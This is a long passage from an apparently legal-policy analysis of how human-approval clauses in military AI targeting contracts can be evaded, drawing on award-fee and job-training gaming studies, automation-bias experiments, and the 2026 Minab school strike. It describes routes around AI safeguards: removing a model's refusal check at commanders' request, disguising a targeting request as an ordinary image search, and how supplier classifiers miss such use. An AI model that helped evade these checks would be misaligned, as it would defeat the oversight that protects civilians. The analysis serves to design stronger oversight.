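The European rulings have no direct force in an American contract dispute. They apply a statute that protects individuals from automated decisions, while a supplier can enforce only what the department promised. A board might find the five signs useful for interpreting an undefined word such as "approve", but the department would object that data protection law is no guide to how soldiers use that word. The supplier would do better to write the signs into the contract than to rely on a board adopting them.

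The American cases are easier to apply to military contracts, because the court in *Lokken* applied ordinary contract principles to a promise about who decides. A clause saying "an officer shall decide" would support a similar claim. But judges are used to reviewing insurers' decisions and tend to be much more cautious about second-guessing a commander, so they would probably defer more to the department than to UnitedHealth.

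Combat often leaves less time for review than insurance does. If a missile will land in 90 seconds, nobody can demand the review that a hospital bill should get, and a board should accept a quick judgement by a well-trained operator. Time pressure is a weak justification for quick approval of planned attacks. The officer in the example approved the list two hours before the drones left, so time pressure would not explain why the approval took one minute.

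Military strikes probably call for stricter review, because nobody can reverse a mistaken one, whereas Uber can reopen an account and an insurer can pay a claim late.

Proof is a bigger obstacle. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber because the company failed to substantiate its account of human review, and the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance. But a supplier before a board would normally have to prove that the officer did not exercise judgement. With as little evidence as there was in *Uber*, the supplier would probably lose unless the contract required the department to prove that a real review took place. The supplier also might not get the broad disclosure that the UnitedHealth plaintiffs won, because the government can resist handing over classified records.

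The plaintiffs in the civilian cases also knew that they had lost a job, a loan or medical care, and the law gave them a way to sue. The people in the vehicles are not parties to the supplier's contract, and those who survive may never learn that an AI model selected them. Only the supplier could bring a contract claim, and it may not know that the strike took place.

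## How can a clause be obeyed on paper and evaded in practice?

People can follow the words of a clause without doing what its drafters wanted, and without lying about it. After the strike on the thirty vehicles, the department could truthfully report that an officer had approved every target. Studies of two other government programmes suggest that this can happen with both vague and precise terms. Whoever judges compliance can interpret a vague term leniently, and people can satisfy a precise term while neglecting its purpose.

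### Evidence from award fees and job training

The Pentagon pays some contractors an award fee, a bonus that depends on officials' opinion of their work. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether these bonuses worked. Its auditors randomly sampled 93 of the 597 contracts that offered award fees or similar incentives, interviewed the officials in charge, and compared the payments with the results.

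The auditors estimated that the department had paid $8 billion in award fees regardless of how the programmes turned out. The median contract had paid 90% of the available fee. Development costs for the F/A-22 fighter rose by 47%, yet its main contractor received 91% of the fee. The criteria were often loose. One Navy shipbuilding contract tied half of its award fee, $28 million, to matters such as how responsive the contractor was and whether its data arrived on time.

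This happened even though, according to the officials, most of the contracts had trained evaluation boards that met as planned. Earlier research cited by GAO had found that many board members began by assuming the contractor deserved the full fee, then looked for reasons to deduct. An officer who assumes that a model's targets are correct, and looks only for obvious errors, reviews them in much the same way.

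The Airborne Laser, a missile defence programme, shows how a firmer test can change what a contractor is paid. Its contractor had received 95% of the available fee despite delays and rising costs. In June 2002 the department tied the fee to a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed that goal and received none of the $73.6 million on offer.

Four years after the first study, GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) found that stricter rules had saved money where officials applied them. Across 50 Pentagon contracts, auditors expected savings of more than $450 million by late 2010 because officials no longer routinely gave contractors a second chance at fees they had failed to earn. Clearer criteria would save another $68 million. Other programmes did not change their practices, and some paid up to 84% of the fee for merely satisfactory work.

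In those contracts the department was judging someone else's work and spending its own money. Under a human-involvement clause it would be judging its own conduct, so it would have even less reason to be strict.

Precise measures failed differently in a federal job-training programme created in 1982. More than 620 local centres ran the training, and those that met their targets received modest budget increases. The main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept unsuccessful trainees' cases open for two or three years, so the Labor Department now required centres to close a case after 90 days without training services.

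Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that centres, on average, closed the cases of employed trainees at once but kept unemployed trainees on the books until they found work or the 90 days ran out. If centres had reported results on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower. Centres also chose when to report failures around the end of the financial year. Those just above their target delayed reporting them, while those comfortably above it or too far below to reach it reported them before the year ended.

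Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that the timing harmed the programme's real goal as well as making the figures misleading. The centres that used it most produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings, which they attribute to staff spending time on managing cases instead of training people. Weaker centres may also have had more failures to hide, so the comparison alone does not establish the cause.

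In 1990 the Labor Department began measuring employment three months after training centres closed a case. Courty and Marschke then surveyed administrators, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant questions said staff had started monitoring former trainees until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare or transport and pressed employers to keep people on, but all the administrators said contact ended after the third month. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found a similar pattern when job-placement contracts moved to paying only for results. Placements seemed to rise for the more employable workers, but the jobs did not last longer.

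A promise of "appropriate human oversight" has the same weakness as the award-fee criteria, because the department can usually find that its oversight was appropriate. If the department instead promises that each image will stay on an officer's screen for ten seconds, the officer can still look elsewhere, which is the weakness of the employment measure. The Airborne Laser contract avoided both problems by testing something very close to the result the department wanted, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether an officer exercised judgement.

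### Changing what the clause covers

The easiest way to evade a clause is to interpret it so that it doesn't apply. Suppose a contract requires an officer to approve each target of an "autonomous weapon", as Directive 3000.09 defines the term. A unit flies a drone that can find and attack trucks by itself, but the unit's manual tells the operator to press a consent button first. If the department therefore classes the drone as semi-autonomous, the clause doesn't apply, even if the operator presses the button for a whole convoy without looking at the trucks.

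A drone's label can depend on its operating procedure, as with Anduril's Altius. Just Security describes a similar dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator fully performs its precision strikes. But after a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya, where it may have attacked convoys and retreating forces without a data link to an operator, some analysts called it fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

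A clause is open to this argument when it defines the duty by the type of weapon. Carson's imagined Pentagon lawyer treated "surveillance" in the same way. A duty that covered every attack using the model's output would be much less open to that argument.

The department could also concede that the clause covers AI that "makes targeting decisions" but describe the supplier's model as decision support. For example, suppose the model ranks fifty buildings as possible command posts and recommends a weapon for each of the top three, and an officer with no other information attacks those three. On the department's reading, the officer made all three decisions, so the clause would not cover the model.

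David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The distinction is sound in clear cases, since a map that highlights radar sites does not choose which to bomb, but it is harder to apply to newer tools. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software agents intended to do this. According to Just Security, the company Scale AI has described agents that would "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps.

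A drafter can therefore tell little from the label "decision support" about how much the officer decided. The drafter would do better to ask what the officer could have known about the building without the model.

### Moving or thinning the approval

A clause may require an officer's approval "before any attack" without limiting how long before. Suppose that on Monday a commander approves attacks on "all mobile missile launchers in the valley". On Thursday a drone finds a lorry, the model classifies it as a launcher, and the drone destroys it. The department can cite Monday's order as the required approval, although nobody had seen the lorry when the commander signed the order.

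Directive 3000.09's narrow definition of a target group makes evasion somewhat harder, but the Defense Department may not read its policy strictly. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the department interpreted the 2023 version as allowing human judgement to replace human beings. Craig Martell, then its chief AI officer, said someone would always be accountable, but he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

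Approval by area is sometimes the only workable kind. A ship under missile attack cannot wait for an officer to consider each missile. A clause can permit such approvals only against incoming weapons, or make them lapse after a stated time or when the target moves.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 may change the officer's role earlier in the process. The department has not published it, but Bloomberg saw internal documents. According to Amoussou's account of Bloomberg's report, the existing procedures are based on a human operator starting each action, while under the new text AI would start some steps under a person's supervision. A Joint Chiefs of Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from past operations. A defence official said that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets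 autonomously, and that military leaders still decide when to use force.

That account does not show the department evading a contract. But the official's assurance could also be true if the person had a much smaller role, and might now only respond to a plan that software began. If supervising the software becomes normal practice, the department could cite that practice before a board as evidence of trade usage, and argue that "human oversight" in a contract signed after April 2026 means no more than that. A supplier could fairly reply that it did not know of an unpublished doctrine.

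Whether a clause allows batch approval depends on small details of wording. If a contract provides that "an officer shall approve all targets", software can display thirty vehicles with a single "approve all" button, and one click satisfies the clause. "An officer shall approve each target separately" rules out the button. But it still allows cursory approval, because the officer can click thirty times in a row without opening an image.

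The best-known account of cursory approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

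The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to check the 20-second figure against records. But the military's reply describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts of the review could be true. The existence of Uber's written procedure likewise did not show that its staff influenced the outcome. The reply also illustrates the previous route, because calling the system a database makes it sound like decision support. The officer in the running example spent one minute on thirty vehicles, which would have taken ten minutes at 20 seconds each.

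A clause that requires an officer to "review and approve" each target can be obeyed on paper and evaded in practice unless it describes the review. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that incentives, automation bias and political pressure undermine oversight in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, even though it nominally satisfies a human-in-the-loop requirement. If they are right, describing the review will help only if the officer also has the time and freedom to carry it out.

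### Dividing the work

Several systems can together select a target even though none does so alone. Suppose the supplier's model scores buildings by how likely enemy fighters are to use them. A second company's program adds every building that scores above 80 to a target list, a third program assigns the weapons, and an officer approves the finished plan. If the contract only forbids the supplier's model to "select targets", the department can argue that the model merely produced scores.

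The European judges in the SCHUFA case rejected a similar division of work because it would have let companies escape the rule. An American board might be less willing to reject it if the contract specifically restricted one system. The supplier could avoid this problem with wording that covers any target "selected wholly or partly on the basis of" the model's output.

Language models make this division more likely because they can do many of the intermediate tasks. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents used for data fusion, intelligence analysis and battle management pose a distinctive risk to human judgement that militaries may be unable to remove. These tasks come before anyone proposes an attack, so a restriction on "directing weapons" would probably not cover them. Yet an agent that selects which reports to combine can determine what the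 officer believes about a building.

Companies can divide the contracts as well as the software. A developer might let an integrator use its model for targeting only if an officer approves each target. The integrator might then sell the combined system to the department for "any lawful use". If a commander switches off the approval screen and carries out an attack, the department has broken no promise. The integrator may have broken its promise to the developer, but it did not carry out the attack and may not know about it.

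The Pentagon is making this route more permanent. According to Bloomberg Government, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. A developer that supplies a model through Maven could refuse to deliver it until the integrator gets a matching promise from the department.

### Exceptions and weaker safeguards

Most workable clauses need an exception for emergencies. Suppose a clause lets commanders skip individual approval "where operational necessity requires". On the first night of a campaign, with missiles approaching, a commander issues an order invoking the exception. Six weeks later the missiles have stopped, but nobody has withdrawn the order, and drones are still attacking parked vehicles under it. The exception has no end date, and the person who benefits from it decides whether it applies.

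Award fees show how readily an exception becomes routine. Under Army, Navy and Air Force guidance, officials were rarely to give contractors a second chance at an unearned fee, but GAO's 2005 study estimated that they did so on 52% of award-fee contracts. The Joint Strike Fighter programme moved all of its unearned fees into a reserve from which the contractors could still earn them. An emergency exception to a human-involvement clause would be harder to leave in place by accident if it expired after 24 hours and each renewal required written reasons from a more senior officer.

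Weakening a model's safeguards can defeat a clause without changing its text. For example, a model might refuse to rank people for attack until the user confirms that an officer has examined each file. Commanders complain that the refusals slow them down, and the supplier removes the check because its contract obliges it to adjust safety settings on request, as Google's reportedly does. The department still has the same duty, but the software no longer stops an attack that breaches it.

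A supplier may also lack the right to keep the check. According to thezvi, who doesn't vouch for the legal view, Anthropic and the department both cared so much about "all lawful use" because they believed the phrase would make it illegal to build a safety stack that deliberately refused lawful requests. A drafter can avoid the question by stating that the supplier may keep the named checks even for lawful requests.

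Users can also evade a safety stack that nobody has changed. An analyst could ask the model to find every vehicle that resembles a set of photographs without mentioning that the matches will go to a drone unit. The request would look like an ordinary image search.

### Bad faith and drift

Some of these failures are deliberate, as when someone orders officers to approve every target or arranges the software so that no single system falls under the clause. Others happen without anyone trying to evade the clause. An officer might open every image in the first week and find no mistakes. If by the tenth week the model is producing three times as many targets and the unit has no extra staff, the officer may open only one image in ten.

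Drift of this kind seems a serious risk because AI increases the number of targets much faster than militaries add reviewers. The Maven figures from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imply a hundredfold rise in output per person. Software did much of the extra work, but the remaining staff were still responsible for the result. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

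The software can also change after the contract is signed. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes military AI as ranging from analytic tools to increasingly autonomous systems, and says that the degree of autonomy directly shapes how people take part in decisions. A supplier might sign a clause for a model that sorts reports and find, several updates later, that the same clause governs one that proposes attacks.

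Wording against bad faith should forbid particular acts. For example:

> The department shall not order or reward the approval of targets regardless of the evidence, or divide an attack among systems in a way that takes it outside this clause.

The second half depends on the arrangement's effect, so the supplier does not have to show why the department chose it. That avoids the higher standard of proof that *Am-Pro* set for accusations of dishonesty.

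A ban on such orders does not prevent officers from reviewing targets less carefully as they tire over weeks of work, because nobody ordered them to. To address this drift, the contract needs limits that a heavy workload alone can breach, such as a maximum number of targets per officer per hour. When officers reached the limit, the department would have to add staff or slow the flow of targets. If it did neither, it would be in breach regardless of its intentions.

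Numerical limits are open to the same kind of manipulation as the measures used at the job-training centres. A commander could meet an hourly limit by listing absent officers on the log. Courty and Marschke argue that designers cannot foresee all such responses, because the people who work with a measure every day know better how to manipulate it. The designers learn of the problem only once the measure is in force, and then have to revise it. The Labor Department took until 1990 to replace the main measure in a programme that began in 1982. A two-year prototype agreement would end long before a revision that slow, so when the parties sign, they should set dates for revising the limits, perhaps every six months.

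## What records and tests would show that a person exercised judgement?

An approval click shows that somebody using an officer's account pressed a button at a certain time, but not whether the officer looked at the target or would have noticed a mistake. GZERO Media (2026) relays Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came round, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets with little idea why the software had flagged them. In a log, his clicks would look the same as those of a colleague who had studied every image.

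To tell the two officers apart, an investigator needs a fuller record of each decision and the results of tests with known answers. Experiments on how people use machine advice suggest what that evidence should include.

### How readily people follow machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task, deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants completed five practice rounds, then ten harder ones that hid some of the aircraft's features and allowed only seven or ten seconds. In most of the harder rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

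Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the estimated chance of a switch was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching may often have been sensible, because the average participant had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

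A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated good switches from bad ones. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

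Military training may explain the gap, but the study did not test training directly, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. The study also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the software raised no alarm. Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but the measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

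Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a much stronger effect. In the first of their two experiments, 135 people acted as drone operators. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases and their decision on whether to fire in 62%. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

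Holbrook and colleagues did not intend their task to copy real targeting. Their participants could not look at the marked image again, whereas the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. The experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that people rely most on advice they cannot check. An officer who receives a list of thirty vehicles without the images is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

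Written reasons are weaker evidence of judgement than they may seem. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer. After the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human had almost the same effect. The cadets cited outcomes, duties and personal values, as well as trust in the adviser, to explain their choices. They may have been sincere, but anyone who read only their explanations could have missed how closely their answers followed the advice.

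*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, summarises research on possible ways to reduce over-reliance. People rely less on bad advice if they must decide before they see it. A system's explanations can make over-reliance worse, though they help when they make an answer easy to check. The study also cites recent work on language models in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A well-written paragraph about why a building is a command post could have the same effect on an officer.

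### What to record for each decision

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines AI advice in pathology, describes a useful measure of automation bias: how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. Calculating this requires knowing the first judgement, so the software should show the officer the evidence and ask for a provisional answer before it reveals the model's recommendation. It should also include some images that the model did not flag, because an officer who sees only flagged images already knows the model's recommendation.

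The table shows what a careful review of one of the thirty vehicles might have left behind.

| Question | What the software should store | Example for vehicle 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Name, role, authority and training | Captain A, targeting officer, qualified in March |
| What did they see? | The exact images, text, scores and warnings on the screen, with the age of the intelligence and the model's version | Two drone images from 09:10; "launcher, 91%"; a warning that the last ground report is four days old |
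| What else did they check? | Every other source they opened, and whether it drew on the same data | A radio intercept and the no-strike list |
| How long did they take? | When they opened the evidence, gave a provisional answer and made the final decision | 09:14, 09:16 and 09:19 |
| What did they change? | The provisional answer, the model's recommendation, the final decision and any conditions | "Unsure" became "approve, if still at this location" |
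| Why? | A short reason that cites specific evidence | "Launch rails visible in second image; intercept matches" |

The software can fill in most of these fields. The officer needs to type only the two answers, any conditions and the reason. A long form would leave less time to examine the images. The Senate's draft defence bill would require part of this record.

What officers saw and what else they checked matter most when the intelligence is wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. By one estimate, it killed about 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the US military's initial assessments indicated within a week that it was responsible.

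The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed alerts about outdated intelligence. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

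A good record would have preserved any on-screen warning, who bypassed it and why. It is still unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, and a good record would have shown that too. But a record of a decision cannot include a note that the officer never saw. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite photos with older ones. A conscientious officer could have exercised judgement, left a complete record and still approved the attack.

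The record would also help establish what the software contributed. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators identified heavy reliance on AI as one cause of the strike, along with old intelligence and compressed timelines. Semafor's sources, however, blamed people. In late October the inquiry was still unpublished, and retired general David Petraeus could say only that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

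The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a reason to record where each check got its data, because a second model that reads the same outdated database would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

### What signed logs can and cannot prove

The department would normally keep these records itself, so the supplier needs some assurance that nobody rewrites them after a bad strike. Chained digital signatures can provide it:

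1. The software begins the record for vehicle 17 with the "hash" of the record for vehicle 16. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. When the officer has decided, the software calculates a hash of the whole record for vehicle 17, which will go into the record for vehicle 18.
3. The officer's identity card signs that hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.
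4. At the end of each day, the software sends the latest hash to someone outside the unit.

Suppose after a mistaken strike someone changes the review time for vehicle 17 from two seconds to two minutes. The hash of that record will no longer match the copy stored in the next record. To hide the edit, the forger would have to recalculate and re-sign every later record. An administrator who controlled all the keys could do that, but the new chain's final hash would differ from the one the outsider holds.

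The outsider could be the supplier. A hash does not disclose the record's contents, provided the software first adds random characters so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess. The department's security officials would still have to approve sending the hash off a classified network.

Signatures protect a record only after someone has made it, so if an officer types a false reason, the log will preserve it. An auditor can't tell from the log whether a colleague borrowed the officer's card and PIN, or whether the officer was looking at the screen. The log will also omit any attack that nobody entered. To find missing entries, an auditor would have to compare the log with a separate source, such as the count of weapons each unit released.

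### Tests with known answers

A seeded test case is a known error placed among real recommendations to see whether the reviewer catches it. For example, the software might label a school bus as a missile launcher. Real errors are a poor substitute because they may be rare and may go undiscovered for months. An accurate model can also make its users less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

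If the contract requires officers to catch at least 90% of such errors, showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 29 cases. An officer who catches exactly 90% of errors will catch 29 in a row with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Because that is less than 5%, an officer who catches all 29 meets the standard. Twenty-eight cases would be too few, since 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2%.

If the contract allows one miss, the calculation must add the chance of exactly one miss to the chance of none. With 46 cases, the total is 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or about 4.8%. The table also shows how often good officers would pass.

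| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance that an officer who catches 95% passes | Chance that an officer who catches 98% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

The shortest test would therefore fail many competent people. An officer who catches 95% of errors, well above the standard, would fail it about three times in four. A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer and gives the same assurance. Even then, one failed test better justifies retraining or a second test than declaring a breach.

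These figures apply only to the kind of error in the test. An officer who spots 29 school buses may still miss a school on a former naval base, so some cases should involve old images, missing reports and ignored warnings. The calculation also assumes that the officer can't recognise the test cases. The results apply only to whoever took the test. If 14 officers share 29 cases, each sees about two, which is very little evidence about any one of them.

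Seeding false targets into live operations is dangerous because a missed test case could become a real attack. The software would have to remove every test case before the list reached a weapon, and engineers would have to prove that it did so reliably. Replaying past recommendations in training is safer, but officers who know they are in training may be more careful than usual. Spread over a month, 29 cases are about one a day for each officer.

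### The time that the pace of strikes allowed

Nobody has established that ten minutes is the right amount of time to review a target, but it is enough for an officer to open several images and consult a second source. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. Finishing them in one day would require 14 people working 12-hour shifts without a break.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Maven's capacity is apparently much higher, since Manson told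 GZERO that language models had raised it from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

| Pace | Targets a day | Review time at ten minutes each | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the war | 1,000 | 167 hours | 14 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 57 hours | 5 |
| After three weeks | 300–500 | 50–83 hours | 5–7 |
| Reported capacity with language models | 5,000 | 833 hours | 70 |

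For most of the campaign, then, a handful of reviewers could have spent ten minutes on every target. The force would have needed more reviewers if they also had to review candidates that commanders rejected, or if two people had to check each target. But even twice as many would be a small number for a force that carried out thousands of strikes, so the pace alone does not justify a cursory review.

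It doesn't show that officers only glanced, either. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, as The Decoder notes, so some of those struck on the first day may have had hours of attention in earlier weeks. Maven could also leave more time for judgement. Its founding director, the retired Marine colonel Drew Cukor, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without losing rigour. The decision record would show whether officers use the time they save to review targets more closely or to process more of them.

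Qualified reviewers may be harder to find than the arithmetic suggests. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. According to Michigan Public (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth has also made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders check whether targets are military sites.

The Army's ambitions would leave much less time. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that its leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions in one hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. She separately describes a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. She does not say that those 20 would make all 1,000 decisions, but if they did, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Ten minutes per decision would require 167 people reviewing at the same time.

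### Pairing measures to expose gaming

The job-training centres described earlier learned to satisfy whichever measure the government used. A unit under pressure could do the same with any of the measures above, so each needs a second measure that the unit could not satisfy in the same way.

| Measure | How a unit could game it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent with the evidence | Officers leave images open while they do something else | A low catch rate on seeded test cases |
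| Provisional answers | Officers enter "approve" every time | Wrong answers on images that the model did not flag |
| Catch rate on seeded cases | Someone warns the officers, or the tests are too easy | Much longer reviews of test cases than of real ones, and a second test written by outsiders |
| Catch rate on seeded cases | Officers reject anything doubtful | A high rejection rate for targets known to be valid |
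| Written reasons | Officers paste standard text or have a language model write it | Repeated wording, and a spot check of whether the cited detail appears in the image |
| Share of targets rejected | Staff add weak candidates so that officers can reject them | A fresh review of a random sample of approved targets |
| Targets per officer per hour | The log lists absent officers | Duty rosters and building-access records |
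| Approvals in the signed log | Staff leave some attacks out | The number of weapons released |

The pairs work best when different people control each measure. If the unit that writes the reasons also writes the seeded tests, it can make both look good. A weapons count from the logistics staff is harder to adjust, because they need an accurate count to order replacements.

A second measure can also protect a good officer. An officer who recognises tanks in three seconds will have suspiciously short review times, but a high catch rate would show that the short reviews were enough.

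### Who can look at the evidence

Even the best records are of little use to a supplier if only the officer's superiors can read them. Five kinds of reviewer might be able to examine the records, and each would see a different part of the decision.

| Reviewer | What they are best placed to see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier, through its own cloud service | Requests to the model and the model's answers | What officers did with an answer after it left the model |
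| Outside auditors with security clearances | The decision records that the contract opens to them | Records that the department restricts to a smaller group |
| The Pentagon's testers | How officers perform in trials, including seeded tests | How reviews change after weeks of combat |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Records and witnesses from real strikes | Sensitive matters on which the secretary blocks an inquiry |
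| GAO | Problems across whole programmes | Some intelligence records, and most individual decisions |

OpenAI makes the strongest claim for supplier monitoring. It says that because its models run only in the cloud, it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by using classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests). This is plausible for an obvious request, such as an order to steer an armed drone. But if an analyst asks for the coordinates of thirty vehicles and copies them into another program, OpenAI's logs would end with the coordinates and would not show whether an officer opened images of the vehicles or whether drones attacked them.

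A supplier that works through an integrator may see even less. According to CSIS, a Maven user can select a target, compare the available weapons, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the system. The fullest record is therefore probably in Maven, which the department controls, rather than with the company that supplied the language model. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the school strike, he said he did not know.

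Outside auditors could match the supplier's logs with the department's decision records, which neither side can do alone. They would need more than security clearances, because officials may share classified information only with people who need it for their work. Even inside the military, that group can be very small. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews about the school strike. A contract should therefore name the records that auditors may read and the networks on which they may read them.

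The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation examines whether major systems work in realistic conditions, and reports to both Congress and the secretary. This office would be well suited to designing seeded tests, but its trials usually take place before a system enters full use, so they would not reveal the drift towards careless review described earlier.

The inspector general can investigate real operations and examine classified files. But federal law lets the secretary of defense stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if he considers this necessary for national security. Congress must then receive notice. A review of how officers approved targets in a current war could easily involve such plans or intelligence.

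GAO does not answer to the secretary. For prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, the law generally requires a clause that lets GAO examine the supplier's records. Its access to intelligence records is more limited, and it mostly studies programmes, not individual strikes. Programme studies can still be valuable. In 2020 GAO drew attention to long-standing problems with the military's target database, according to The Decoder, six years before outdated information in that database contributed to the attack on the school.

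None of these government reviewers has to share its findings with a supplier, and even Congress can wait a long time for the department's findings. In July, more than four months after the school strike, senators were still asking for the investigation. A US official told Cohen that it was delayed because it had to examine failures going back years. By then the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such an important strike, though the official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

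Even a reviewer with full access may not be able to tell which model proposed a target. Maven combined 179 data sources in 2024, and an analyst can retype a model's answer into a slide or message. The supplier could attach an identification number to each answer, and the department could promise to keep that number with the target until the strike is over. An auditor could then trace a target from the model's first suggestion to the officer's decision and the weapon's release. If a target matched one of the model's answers but had no number, the auditor could start by investigating how it was chosen.

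## Who can enforce the clause, and what can they obtain?

Suppose the supplier's contract requires an officer to approve each vehicle separately, and the decision records show that the officer approved all thirty without opening an image. Even then, the supplier could usually obtain only money, and probably very little, because the strike caused it no financial loss. A contract tribunal could not have stopped the strike and would not order the department to review the next one properly.

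### A standard contract

Under a standard procurement contract, the supplier would follow the Contract Disputes Act of 1978:

1. The supplier sends a written claim to the contracting officer within six years of the date when it knew, or should have known, of the breach. If it wants money, it must name an exact sum and certify any claim above $100,000.
2. The contracting officer decides within 60 days or, for a larger claim, sets a date for the decision. Silence counts as a refusal.
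3. The supplier appeals to a board within 90 days or sues in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

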